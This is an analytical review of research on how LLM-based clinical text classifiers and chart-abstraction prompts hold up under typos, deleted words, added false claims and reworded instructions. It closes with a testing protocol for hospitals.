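Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, altered texts for three tasks. In the first two, the model classified tweets by sentiment (two labels) and medical abstracts by disease category (three labels). In the third, it answered a question about a patient's note. Only the abstracts and notes were health text, since the tweets came from a general collection for detecting emotions.

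The paper tests a GPT model and a Llama model, both prompted with five examples, and BlueBERT, a smaller biomedical model trained on each classification task. It was submitted in September 2025, so it includes no models from 2026.

The table shows the percentage change in performance relative to the unaltered texts, so a drop from 80 to 76 counts as 5%. Each row covers 24 results, one for each of three levels in each of eight combinations of model and task.

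| Alteration | Levels | Rose | Fell by under 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 10%, 30%, 50% | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 10%, 20%, 30% | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Removing words did the most damage, but it can also remove the information needed to classify a text. If an abstract loses the name of the disease, a human reader might not be able to categorise it either. Joshi and colleagues do not report checking whether people could still label the altered texts.

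The levels are also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues define the level of typing errors as a share of all characters, but they also describe choosing a share of the words and altering 20% to 50% of the letters in each. By the second description, well over half of the characters would be unchanged at the 50% level. Homophones were tested only up to the 30% level, which may partly explain their milder effect.

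The abstract reports that performance was stable or improved in 151 of 270 cases (56%), including 38 (14% of all cases) where it improved. This total counts each classification result four times, as accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and each question-answering result three times. The table above counts each result once, which leaves the stable or improved share at 56% but lowers the improved share to 7%.

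The next table separates the models on the two classification tasks. Each row has 36 results, from nine alterations and four measures.

| Model | Task | Rose | Fell by under 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Sentiment | 6 | 2 | 19 | 9 |
| GPT | Abstracts | 13 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama | Sentiment | 0 | 19 | 14 | 3 |
| Llama | Abstracts | 0 | 15 | 21 | 0 |
| BlueBERT | Sentiment | 0 | 16 | 20 | 0 |
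| BlueBERT | Abstracts | 0 | 28 | 8 | 0 |

For the two prompted classifiers, 70 of 144 results (49%) were stable or improved, so the claim of "more than half" depends on including the results for BlueBERT and question answering. BlueBERT was stable in 44 of 72 results and never lost more than half its score.

Some of GPT's largest losses may come from declining to choose a label rather than misreading the text. The prompt asked for a short justification and told the model to say so if it could not give one. Following this instruction may have led GPT to leave tweets with half their words missing unlabelled, which would count as errors.

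Every prompt for GPT and Llama contained five examples, so the study can't show whether examples made them steadier.

### Medical terms and other words

Joshi and colleagues expected changes to medical terms to do more harm than changes to other words, but found limited support for this. On the question-answering task, they grouped prompts by the share of altered words that were medical. The score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, tended to fall as that share rose, but while the differences were visible when 10% of words were altered, they were not visible at higher levels.

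This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical terms, because a question with more medical terms will have more of them altered and may also be harder to answer in its original form. A fairer test would alter the same number of medical and non-medical words in the same question.

For classification, the evidence comes from reading individual cases. Altering words such as "in" usually had little effect, while altering the main medical terms lowered accuracy. An exception was an abstract about gallbladder cancer, which the dataset labels a digestive disease but the model had labelled a neoplasm (a tumour). When "carcinoma" or "cancer" was altered, the model switched to the digestive label, which counted as correct.

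The model probably did not get better here. Gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a digestive disease, so the original answer was reasonable, and the alteration only hid the evidence for it. Some of the reported improvements may be like this one.

According to MIT IMES's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, formatting errors such as extra white space caused meaningful changes in models' responses to patient messages.

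### A false claim before the prompt

Zhao and Yang tested four small models on 100 texts from each of three datasets. The first contains tweets to be labelled as for, against or neutral towards COVID-19 vaccines. The second contains research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe from a passage, and the third contains medical exam questions with four options. Zhao and Yang do not mention including any examples in their prompts.

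Each prompt had two altered versions. One began with a false health claim, chosen for its similarity to the text, and a note that evidence did not support the claim. The other replaced medical terms with everyday ones but left any accompanying passage unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Unaltered | False claim added | Everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|
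| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 45.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0 | 54.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 |

The false claims lowered scores by 7.2 points on average, and everyday terms lowered them by 1.4. The average loss from the false claims was 12 points on the vaccine tweets, 6 on the research questions and 3.5 on the exam questions.

Adding a false claim changed 5% to 11% of Llama's labels and 15% to 38% of Mistral's, depending on the dataset. Qwen and GPT-4.1 nano each changed about 19.5% of their labels on average. The abstract gives a range of 9% to 38%, which leaves out Llama's lowest figure.

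Zhao and Yang infer from the equal flip rates that GPT-4.1 nano lost more correct answers, while Qwen more often moved from one wrong label to another. Qwen's smaller drop in accuracy could equally have come from correcting more of its errors. The two models' accuracy losses differ by only six texts out of 300.

They also write that the confidence intervals with and without the false claim do not overlap, but in their results they overlap for every model except Mistral. The losses can still be real, because the same texts were tested with and without the claim. GPT-4.1 nano changed about 58 of its 300 answers and ended up with 24 fewer correct. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a fall that large would occur less than once in 500 such experiments.

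Adding a false claim to a prompt is a fair test only if the layout clearly separates the claim from the text the model is supposed to label. One tweet, correctly labeled "favor", reads "If this holds up, it would be so much better than expected #vaccine". All four models got it right until the prompt began with the false claim that natural immunity is always better than immunity from a vaccine. If the claim is clearly separate from the tweet, the author's opinion hasn't changed and the label should still be "favor". If the model reads the claim as part of the tweet, "neutral" is a sensible answer, because the tweet's author now seems to hold mixed views.

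In another case, the question was whether men and women differ in survival after lung cancer surgery. After a claim about which patients get intensive care was added, three of the four models changed their answer from the correct "yes" to "maybe". A careful reader would have ignored the claim because it has no bearing on the question.

Even there, the claim's falsehood may not be the cause. Zhao and Yang did not add a true or irrelevant sentence of the same length for comparison, and Romanou and colleagues had found that putting quotation marks around a question could lower accuracy. The experiment shows that added text easily influences these models, but not that they treated the misinformation as true.

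The smaller losses from substituting everyday terms are even harder to interpret. Llama's loss of 1.7 points is a net change of five answers out of 300, which a few substitutions that changed the meaning could have caused. Tweets also contain few technical terms to replace, so many of the "reworded" tweets may have changed little or not at all.

### Synonyms, sentence structure and medical training

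*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested whether models trained on medical text cope better with rewording. The study appeared in June 2026 but used older models: GPT-3.5 (2022), Llama 3 (2024), BioLlama3 (a medical version of Llama 3), and two small medical models from 2019, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT. The one prompt printed in full contains a case, an instruction and four options, but no examples.

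Alkaeed altered 100 medical exam questions by replacing terms with synonyms ("fever" with "pyrexia") or by restructuring sentences. Comparing Llama 3 with BioLlama3 gives the most direct test of the effect of medical training. The table shows how many points each model lost.

| Measure | Synonyms: Llama 3 | BioLlama3 | Restructuring: Llama 3 | BioLlama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the correct answer (BERTScore) | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
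| Similarity to the correct answer (USE) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| Valid responses | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Instructions followed | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Medical training made no consistent difference to robustness. Alkaeed concludes that BioLlama3 was the most robust model, but its scores fell more than Llama 3's on three of the four measures when sentences were restructured, and results were mixed when words were replaced with synonyms.

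None of these measures is clearly accuracy. Alkaeed defines the response rate as the share of responses that are valid, but in a worked example counts a wrong diagnosis as a failure on this measure. In the conclusion, Alkaeed reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95%, which roughly matches the response rates. It is also unclear how BioBERT and ClinicalBERT produced answers, since they are built to fill in missing words rather than write replies, and Alkaeed used them without further training. Alkaeed nevertheless reports that both followed instructions in over 97% of their valid responses to unaltered questions.

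The alterations can change the meaning of the text. Alkaeed gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", which is the act of listening to the body with that instrument. The restructuring procedure also swaps terms for related ones, so replacing the name of a disease would change the diagnosis.

Alkaeed tried to preserve the prompts' meaning by selecting the altered versions that a program rated most similar to the originals, but acknowledges that similarity scores can miss a negation. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) found the same weakness in language models, which gave high similarity scores to reports that differed only in whether the patient had a back muscle spasm.

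### A trained classifier under the same kind of test

Classifiers that use no prompt can also be fragile. Ming and colleagues tested their classifier of study designs by replacing terms such as diseases, drugs and body parts in articles with others of the same type. In one sentence, they replaced "colorectal cancer" with a late-stage bladder cancer. The label should stay the same after such a change, because a study of how diet affects cancer risk has the same design whichever cancer it concerns.

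In the most severe test, Ming and colleagues replaced every such term they could identify and then randomly deleted, inserted or swapped words. F1, pooled over all labels, fell from 0.668 to 0.573. After the changes, the classifier missed 25.4% of the labels it had correctly assigned to the original articles.

Some of those errors may be justified, because random deletion can remove a word such as "randomized", which may be the only sign of the study's design. Ming and colleagues state that the labels still hold, but describe no check by human readers. Their milder tests avoid this problem because they replace only the topical terms. The classifier also lost accuracy on those tests, and it lost more when they replaced terms with different concepts than when they used synonyms.

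Ming and colleagues then retrained the classifier, hiding the topical terms in half of the training articles and discouraging it from using the article's subject. The share of correct labels lost in the severe test fell to 19.9%, and F1 on unaltered articles rose slightly, to 0.671. This method requires changing the model's weights, which prompting doesn't do, but adding altered texts to the prompt as examples may have a similar effect.

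Nobody tested a prompted classifier on the altered articles behind the 25.4% figure, so that figure doesn't show that trained classifiers are more fragile than prompted ones. *perturber* (2026), which offers a standard set of 68 text alterations, argues more generally that small differences in how researchers build their alterations make robustness figures from different studies "not directly comparable". Joshi and colleagues tested all their models on the same alterations, so their results allow a closer comparison. The trained BlueBERT avoided the worst losses but still lost more than 5% in 28 of 72 results.

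### Checking that the label still holds

A rule about which words may change, like the one Ming and colleagues used, takes little effort to apply to thousands of texts, but it only works if its designer knows which words indicate the label. Ming and colleagues point out that "a 45-year-old man" strongly suggests a report on a single patient, one of their study types, even though it looks like a detail about the subject. In clinical notes, a similar rule would have to leave negations, doses, units, dates and ambiguous abbreviations unchanged.

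*DecisionRobust*, a benchmark published in October 2026, uses two outside language models to screen each altered text. Both must label the text correctly without seeing the answer, and human reviewers then decide whether to keep it. The benchmark also favours alterations that mislead more of the models used to select them, so a classifier's performance will probably drop more on it than on everyday errors.

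Models used to screen health texts may share the fault being tested. If both screening models read "febrile" as "afebrile", they will approve a text whose label has changed. They may also reject a text that a nurse would understand.

Human readers check altered text better when they don't know what result to expect. For *EST-PRM* (2026), a test of programs that grade mathematical reasoning, three annotators reviewed 500 altered solutions without knowing the type of alteration or the programs' scores. They rejected 3.6% of the solutions padded with extra steps, even though the padding was meant to leave the reasoning intact. An unchecked test with that share of faulty items could easily hide a real loss of 2 or 3 points or produce a false one.

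Readers who label health text need clinical knowledge, and they should label both the original and the altered version. Clinicians often disagree about unaltered cases, so a different label on the altered text might not result from the edit. MIT CSAIL's *The MedPerturb Dataset* includes three clinician answers to every question about its 800 original and altered texts.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used such readings to separate the two effects, keeping only the cases in which most clinicians gave the same answer before and after the edit. GPT-4o's accuracy on one of three triage questions still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the text was rewritten in an uncertain tone. This is stronger evidence of fragility than the losses reported by Joshi and colleagues, Zhao and Yang, or Alkaeed, because clinicians had judged that the answer should stay the same.

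Edited texts whose correct label changes are still useful if someone records the new label. *NumPert* (2025) alters numbers so that true claims become false, and measures whether models detect the change. A hospital could alter doses and negations in the same way and report the results separately.

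## Abstracting patient charts under reworded instructions

Medical researchers often need facts that appear only in free-text notes, such as whether a patient lives alone. Turning patient records into structured data is called clinical data abstraction. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) describe it as important for learning about diseases such as cancer in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*. When a language model reads the notes, each field to be filled in becomes a prompted classifier. Noise in the notes and the wording of the question, which may differ between hospital teams, can both change its labels.

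### Twelve professionals write the same instruction

For *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (2024), Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues hired 20 doctors, nurses and other medical professionals to write instructions for 16 tasks. Each person received a description of the task and an invented note. The researchers dropped people who wrote poor instructions or didn't finish, which left 12 wordings per task. Ten tasks were yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a discharge summary shows that the patient has asthma. In the other six, the model had to list items such as drugs. None of the prompts contained examples.

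They scored classification by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best and worst wordings of the same task differed by up to 0.6 in AUROC on the classification tasks and up to 0.4 in F1 on the listing tasks.

These are the largest gaps among seven models and many tasks. The table shows more typical results, averaged over the ten classification tasks. It pairs three general models with models of the same size trained on medical text. The standard deviation is over the 12 wordings.

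| General model | AUROC | Standard deviation | Medical model | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.11 | Asclepius | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.10 | Clinical Camel | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.53 | 0.06 | MedAlpaca | 0.64 | 0.08 |

For classification, these averages don't support Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues' description of the medical models as "especially brittle". Asclepius varied less than its general counterpart. Clinical Camel was much less accurate than Llama 2 13B but varied about as much, and Alpaca was steadier than MedAlpaca only because it scored close to chance under most wordings. The description fits Clinical Camel better on the listing tasks, where its scores usually varied more than those of Llama 2 13B. Mistral 7B, a general model with no medical counterpart in the study, was the best classifier, with an average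 AUROC of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

Even Mistral had a standard deviation of 0.18 when judging whether patients could make their own decisions, a task with only 86 test patients. If few of them had the rarer label, a wording that moved one or two of those patients in the ranking could greatly change the AUROC.

Only about half of the professionals wrote instructions that beat the median fairly consistently, and experience with language models didn't explain which ones did. Some people's instructions did well on most of the models. This is more encouraging than the results for example order, where a good order for one model was often poor for another.

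The wording also changed how accuracy differed between groups of patients. When predicting deaths in hospital, Asclepius had an AUROC up to 0.35 lower for non-White patients than for White patients, depending on the wording, and Llama 2 7B had one up to 0.21 lower. But only 49 of the 160 patients were non-White, and each figure is the largest of 12 gaps, so it overstates the typical gap.

The study probably understates some of the variation in practice because the researchers removed the poorest instructions. On the other hand, the instruction writers couldn't see the model's answers, while a clinician at work could notice bad results and revise the prompt.

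### Searching for a prompt that is accurate and stable

Century Health, a company that runs a chart-abstraction system called CHARM, faces this problem when customers edit its prompts. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, all from the company, tested whether an automatic search can find prompts that survive rewording. They used three tasks:

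- Applicability: does the patient's chart contain the information needed to carry out a clinician's instruction? The labels are yes and no.
- Correctness: did clinicians judge a model's response to such an instruction correct or incorrect?
- Subtype: which form of multiple sclerosis does a neurology note document? There are six labels, including "not documented" and "unknown".

A language model wrote three paraphrases of each prompt. The flip rate appears to be an average over the three, so a rate of 10% could mean that up to 30% of texts changed label under at least one of them.

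Two preliminary experiments suggested that developers have to measure stability directly. On the applicability task, Llama 3 70B had very different flip rates under prompts that were about equally accurate. On the same task, Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared the stability of each MedGemma 4B label with the model's confidence, measured as the gap between the two label probabilities. More confident labels were slightly more stable, but the rank correlation was only 0.204 (p = 0.056). A hospital that checked only the least confident labels would miss many that depend on the prompt's wording.

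The search gives each prompt $P$ a score that combines its accuracy $F$ with its flip rate:

$$J(P) = 0.5 \, F(P) - 0.5 \, \text{Flip}(P)$$

It then works in rounds:

1. Measure the accuracy and flip rate of the current prompt.
2. Collect the texts that it got wrong and those whose labels changed under a paraphrase.
3. Show these failures to a language model and ask for several new prompts.
4. Keep the new prompt with the highest score if it beats the current one.

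For comparison, they ran the same search with accuracy as the only goal. They used 50 texts per task and repeated each search three times. In the table, the figure before each arrow comes from the accuracy-only search, and the figure after it comes from the joint search. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the averages.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
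| Applicability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.827 → 0.787 | 0.078 → 0.047 | 0.375 → 0.370 |
| Applicability | Llama-4 Maverick | 0.633 → 0.527 | 0.309 → 0.036 | 0.162 → 0.246 |
| Applicability | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.653 → 0.647 | 0.249 → 0.242 | 0.202 → 0.203 |
| Correctness | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.680 → 0.653 | 0.089 → 0.018 | 0.296 → 0.318 |
| Correctness | Llama-4 Maverick | 0.607 → 0.573 | 0.229 → 0.169 | 0.189 → 0.202 |
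| Correctness | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.580 → 0.533 | 0.453 → 0.262 | 0.064 → 0.136 |
| Subtype | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.833 → 0.840 | 0.073 → 0.082 | 0.380 → 0.379 |
| Subtype | Llama-4 Maverick | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.220 → 0.196 | 0.274 → 0.242 |
| Subtype | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.873 → 0.880 | 0.171 → 0.156 | 0.351 → 0.362 |

The joint search led to a lower flip rate in eight of the nine settings, though by only 0.007 in one of them. It also led to lower accuracy in seven. The combined score, which the joint search was supposed to maximise, was clearly higher in only five settings. For Llama-4 Maverick on the subtype task, the search that ignored stability found prompts with a better combined score.

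### When stability rewards a useless classifier

The largest improvement in stability was for Llama-4 Maverick on applicability. Its two scores are:

$$0.5 \times 0.633 - 0.5 \times 0.309 = 0.162 \qquad \text{(accuracy only)}$$

$$0.5 \times 0.527 - 0.5 \times 0.036 = 0.246 \qquad \text{(joint)}$$

The joint prompt is much better by this measure, but a classifier that answers "yes" to everything would beat both prompts on a test set with equal numbers of both labels. Its accuracy would be 0.5 and its flip rate 0, giving it a score of 0.25. If one label is more common, a classifier that always gives that label scores even higher.

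With equal weights and balanced labels, a prompt beats always giving the same answer only if its accuracy exceeds 50% by more than its flip rate. The accuracy-only prompt exceeded 50% by 13.3 points but had a flip rate of 30.9%. Of the six settings with two labels, only the two with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above 0.25 after either search.

An accuracy of 52.7% with a flip rate of 3.6% could result from a prompt that pushes the model towards one answer. Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't report how often the model predicted each label, so it isn't clear whether this happened. They also don't report accuracy under the paraphrases, which would show whether the flips corrected errors or introduced them.

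Kolbeinsson and colleagues also appear to have chosen prompts in their search using the same 50 texts that they used for the final figures. If so, some of the gains may come from prompts that happened to suit those texts. They write that they avoided tuning on MedAlign, the source of the first two tasks, because its creators released it only for testing, but choosing prompts by their results on MedAlign is a form of tuning. They don't report how often labels changed when they reran the same prompt.

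### Measuring disagreement without labelled notes

In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) wrote three prompts that asked for the same information and compared them on discharge summaries from an American hospital, without any labelled notes. One prompt described the task in prose, one told the model to quote relevant passages first, and one was a questionnaire. Each asked for 17 facts, such as whether the patient lives alone, to be answered "yes", "no" or "not documented", and for the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 categories.

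Murin compared the prompts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of notes on which two prompts agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each prompt assigned its labels at random but used each label as often as it actually did. Suppose two prompts each label 10 of 100 notes "yes" and the rest "not documented", and agree on 90 notes. Chance would give 82% agreement, since $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$, so kappa is $0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44$. Although the prompts agree on 90% of all notes, they share only 5 of the 10 notes that each labels "yes".

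The table shows results for two sizes of GPT-5.4. The first two rows give the median kappa between prompts, and the last row gives the share of notes for which two prompts led to the same main reason.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| "No" and "not documented" merged | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same main reason for admission | 68–74% | 88–89% |

Most of the disagreement was about missing information. In a larger set of notes processed with GPT-5.4 nano, 68.6% of disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". For example, if a note mentions that the patient's wife drove him home, one reader might infer that he doesn't live alone and answer "no", while another would answer "not documented". A better instruction would specify which inference to make.

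Merging two labels makes some agreement automatic, as Murin acknowledges. He also merged the labels after the models had answered, so the results don't show what would happen if the prompt offered only two answers.

Murin's explanation of the difference between the models appears to be backwards. He attributes reversals like the one on acute kidney injury to the small model confusing "no" with "not documented". On that condition, the larger model's kappa was 39.7 points lower than the small model's with three answers, but 6.1 points higher after merging those two. Merging can close such a gap only if it raises the larger model's kappa more, so the larger model must have had more disagreement between "no" and "not documented".

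Changing the model altered the main reason for admission assigned to a note more often than changing the prompt did. With the same prompt, the two models gave different reasons for 46% to 48% of notes. Murin compares this with about one note in eight when he changed the prompt for the larger model. Changing the prompt for the smaller model, which he later used on a hospital-wide set of 331,793 admissions, altered the reason for 26% to 32% of notes.

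Prompts by independent writers might also disagree more than these three did, because an automatic procedure had rewritten the questionnaire before the main comparisons to remove systematic disagreements with the other two prompts. On the 150 notes used for this, it reduced the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Murin rules out random variation because he set the models to choose the most probable token, but he reports no repeated runs to confirm this.

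High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, since three prompts can lead to the same mistake. A team can use the method to find which fields need attention, but somebody still has to read the notes.

### GPT-5.2 and two human readers

In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) had a senior neurologist and a pre-medical student each mark 17 features, such as tremor or falls, as present or absent in 100 notes. The two disagreed on 165 of the 1,700 decisions, and the neurologist then settled these cases. GPT-5.2 did the same task from written definitions without examples.

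Averaged over the 17 features, kappa was 0.55 between the student and the neurologist, 0.59 between GPT-5.2 and the student, and 0.65 between GPT-5.2 and the neurologist. The next table compares each of the three with the final labels, also averaged over features.

| Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.734 | 0.921 | 0.801 |
| Student | 0.779 | 0.797 | 0.782 |
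| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.599 | 0.852 | 0.690 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.156 | 0.238 | 0.174 |

The neurologist's score benefits from the fact that the neurologist also settled the disagreements. The fine-tuned model was trained on only 80 notes at a time, so its poor result doesn't conflict with the strong results of classifiers trained on thousands of sentences.

GPT-5.2 missed 22 features and marked 83 that were absent from the final labels. On review, Hier and colleagues judged 45 of the 83 to be probably right. Another 16 were negation errors, such as marking ataxia (poor coordination) when the note said "No ataxia". The reviewers could see the evidence GPT-5.2 had cited, which may have made them more likely to accept its labels, and they didn't check the features it had missed.

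The researchers also tested other prompts, with shorter or longer definitions and rules, but on only ten notes. F1 ranged from 0.590 to 0.638 across these prompts and three temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens. They concluded that performance didn't depend strongly on the prompt, but acknowledged that the test was small.

The test is too small to support even that. With the original settings, recall was 0.583 on the ten notes, compared with 0.921 on all 100. Some features probably didn't occur in the ten notes, and the calculation may have counted each as zero. Each feature makes up one seventeenth of the average, so a single changed label on a rare feature can move recall by 0.059, which is more than the whole range of F1 in the test. Comparing the 170 individual labels under each prompt would have been more informative and needed no further model runs.

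### Combining eight prompts

If no single wording is reliable, a developer can use several and combine the answers. Suppose three prompts are each right on 70% of texts and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right on 78.4%. If instead all three are wrong on the same texts, the vote is right on only 70%. Paraphrases sent to the same model are likely to share many errors, so the gain should usually be smaller than it would be with independent errors.

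*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with a baseline that combines eight paraphrased prompts. The models chose a diagnosis from a short list. The table gives averages over six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Brier score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answers, so lower is better.

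| Texts | Diagnoses | Accuracy: one prompt | Eight prompts | Brier score: one prompt | Eight prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases of mouth disease | 3 | 84.1% | 87.2% | 0.072 | 0.137 |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 6 | 51.9% | 61.8% | 0.565 | 0.595 |
| Published case reports | 7 | 46.4% | 52.0% | 0.848 | 0.688 |

Combining answers from eight prompts gave accuracy 3 to 10 points higher than using a single prompt, but the probabilities were worse on two of the three datasets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more prompts, because the single-prompt method took its confidence from label probabilities while the combined method took it from how many prompts agreed. A better test would compare the accuracy of the combined answers with the average accuracy of the eight individual prompts.

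This approach requires eight model calls per text instead of one. A hospital labeling a million notes would have to pay for eight million calls or run its own hardware for about eight times as long.

Agreement between the prompts was also a poor guide to which labels were wrong. On the case reports, it separated errors from correct labels with an AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.760 for the label probabilities from one prompt. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that labels that stay the same when the prompt is reworded may deserve more trust. These results suggest limiting that trust, because a model can make the same mistake under all eight wordings.

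### A test protocol for a clinical classifier

The studies by Ceballos Arroyo, Murin and Hier and their colleagues used prompts without labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues describe their eight prompts without mentioning any, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't say whether theirs contained any. These studies therefore can't show whether examples protect a chart classifier against rewording, so a hospital that plans to use examples has to test this itself.

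*Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) is a useful starting point. They developed the prompt on one set of notes and tested it on another, recorded the model version and settings, and checked that every reply had the required format. However, they used Llama 3.2 for development and the much larger Llama 3.3 for the final test. Using the same model for both is safer, since changing the model altered so many of Murin's labels. Saha and Edgcomb's notes were also synthetic, so a hospital would need real ones.

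The following protocol combines their advice with what the other studies found:

1. Define the labels with the people who will use them. The definition should cover negation, past symptoms and missing information. If nobody needs to distinguish "no" from "not documented", use a single label for both.

2. Have two clinicians label the test notes separately, without seeing the model's answers, and ask a third to settle disagreements. The notes should have the same mix of labels as the hospital's records, with extra positive cases in a separate set if the label is rare.

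3. Ask about ten clinicians or analysts to write the instruction independently. A colleague should check that every version asks the same question. Use half of the versions to develop the prompt and keep the other half for the final test.

4. Fix the model version, the settings and the parser. Save every raw reply, and decide in advance whether an unreadable reply counts as an error or goes to a person.

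5. Run one prompt several times without changing it. If 4% of labels change between identical runs, a flip rate of 5% after rewording is little evidence that the wording matters.

6. Run every wording without examples and then with them. Repeat the second test with several sets of examples and several orders, so that one lucky or unlucky choice doesn't decide the result.

7. For each wording, report precision, recall and the number of unreadable replies. Across wordings, report the flip rate, the worst result and the share of notes labelled correctly every time. Compare all of these with a classifier that always gives the most common label.

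8. Repeat the accuracy figures for different groups of patients, with the number of positive cases in each group.

The hospital should first set the lowest precision and recall it can accept under any wording, and discard prompts that fall short. It should then choose the remaining prompt with the lowest flip rate. A classifier that always answers "no" would fail the first step because its recall is zero, whereas the combined score would have given it credit for stability.

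The number of notes matters as much as the number of wordings. If 5 of 50 labels flip, the true flip rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%. With 40 flips in 400 notes, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%. Rare labels need even more notes, because recall depends only on the positive cases. If 2% of notes are positive, 400 notes contain about eight positives, and each additional missed case lowers recall by over 12 points.

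Once the classifier is in use, the hospital can keep running two or three wordings on a sample of new notes and track how often the results disagree, as Murin did, without labelling anything. A rise in disagreement would be a reason to have clinicians read some of those notes. A new model version needs the full test again, even if the prompt hasn't changed.
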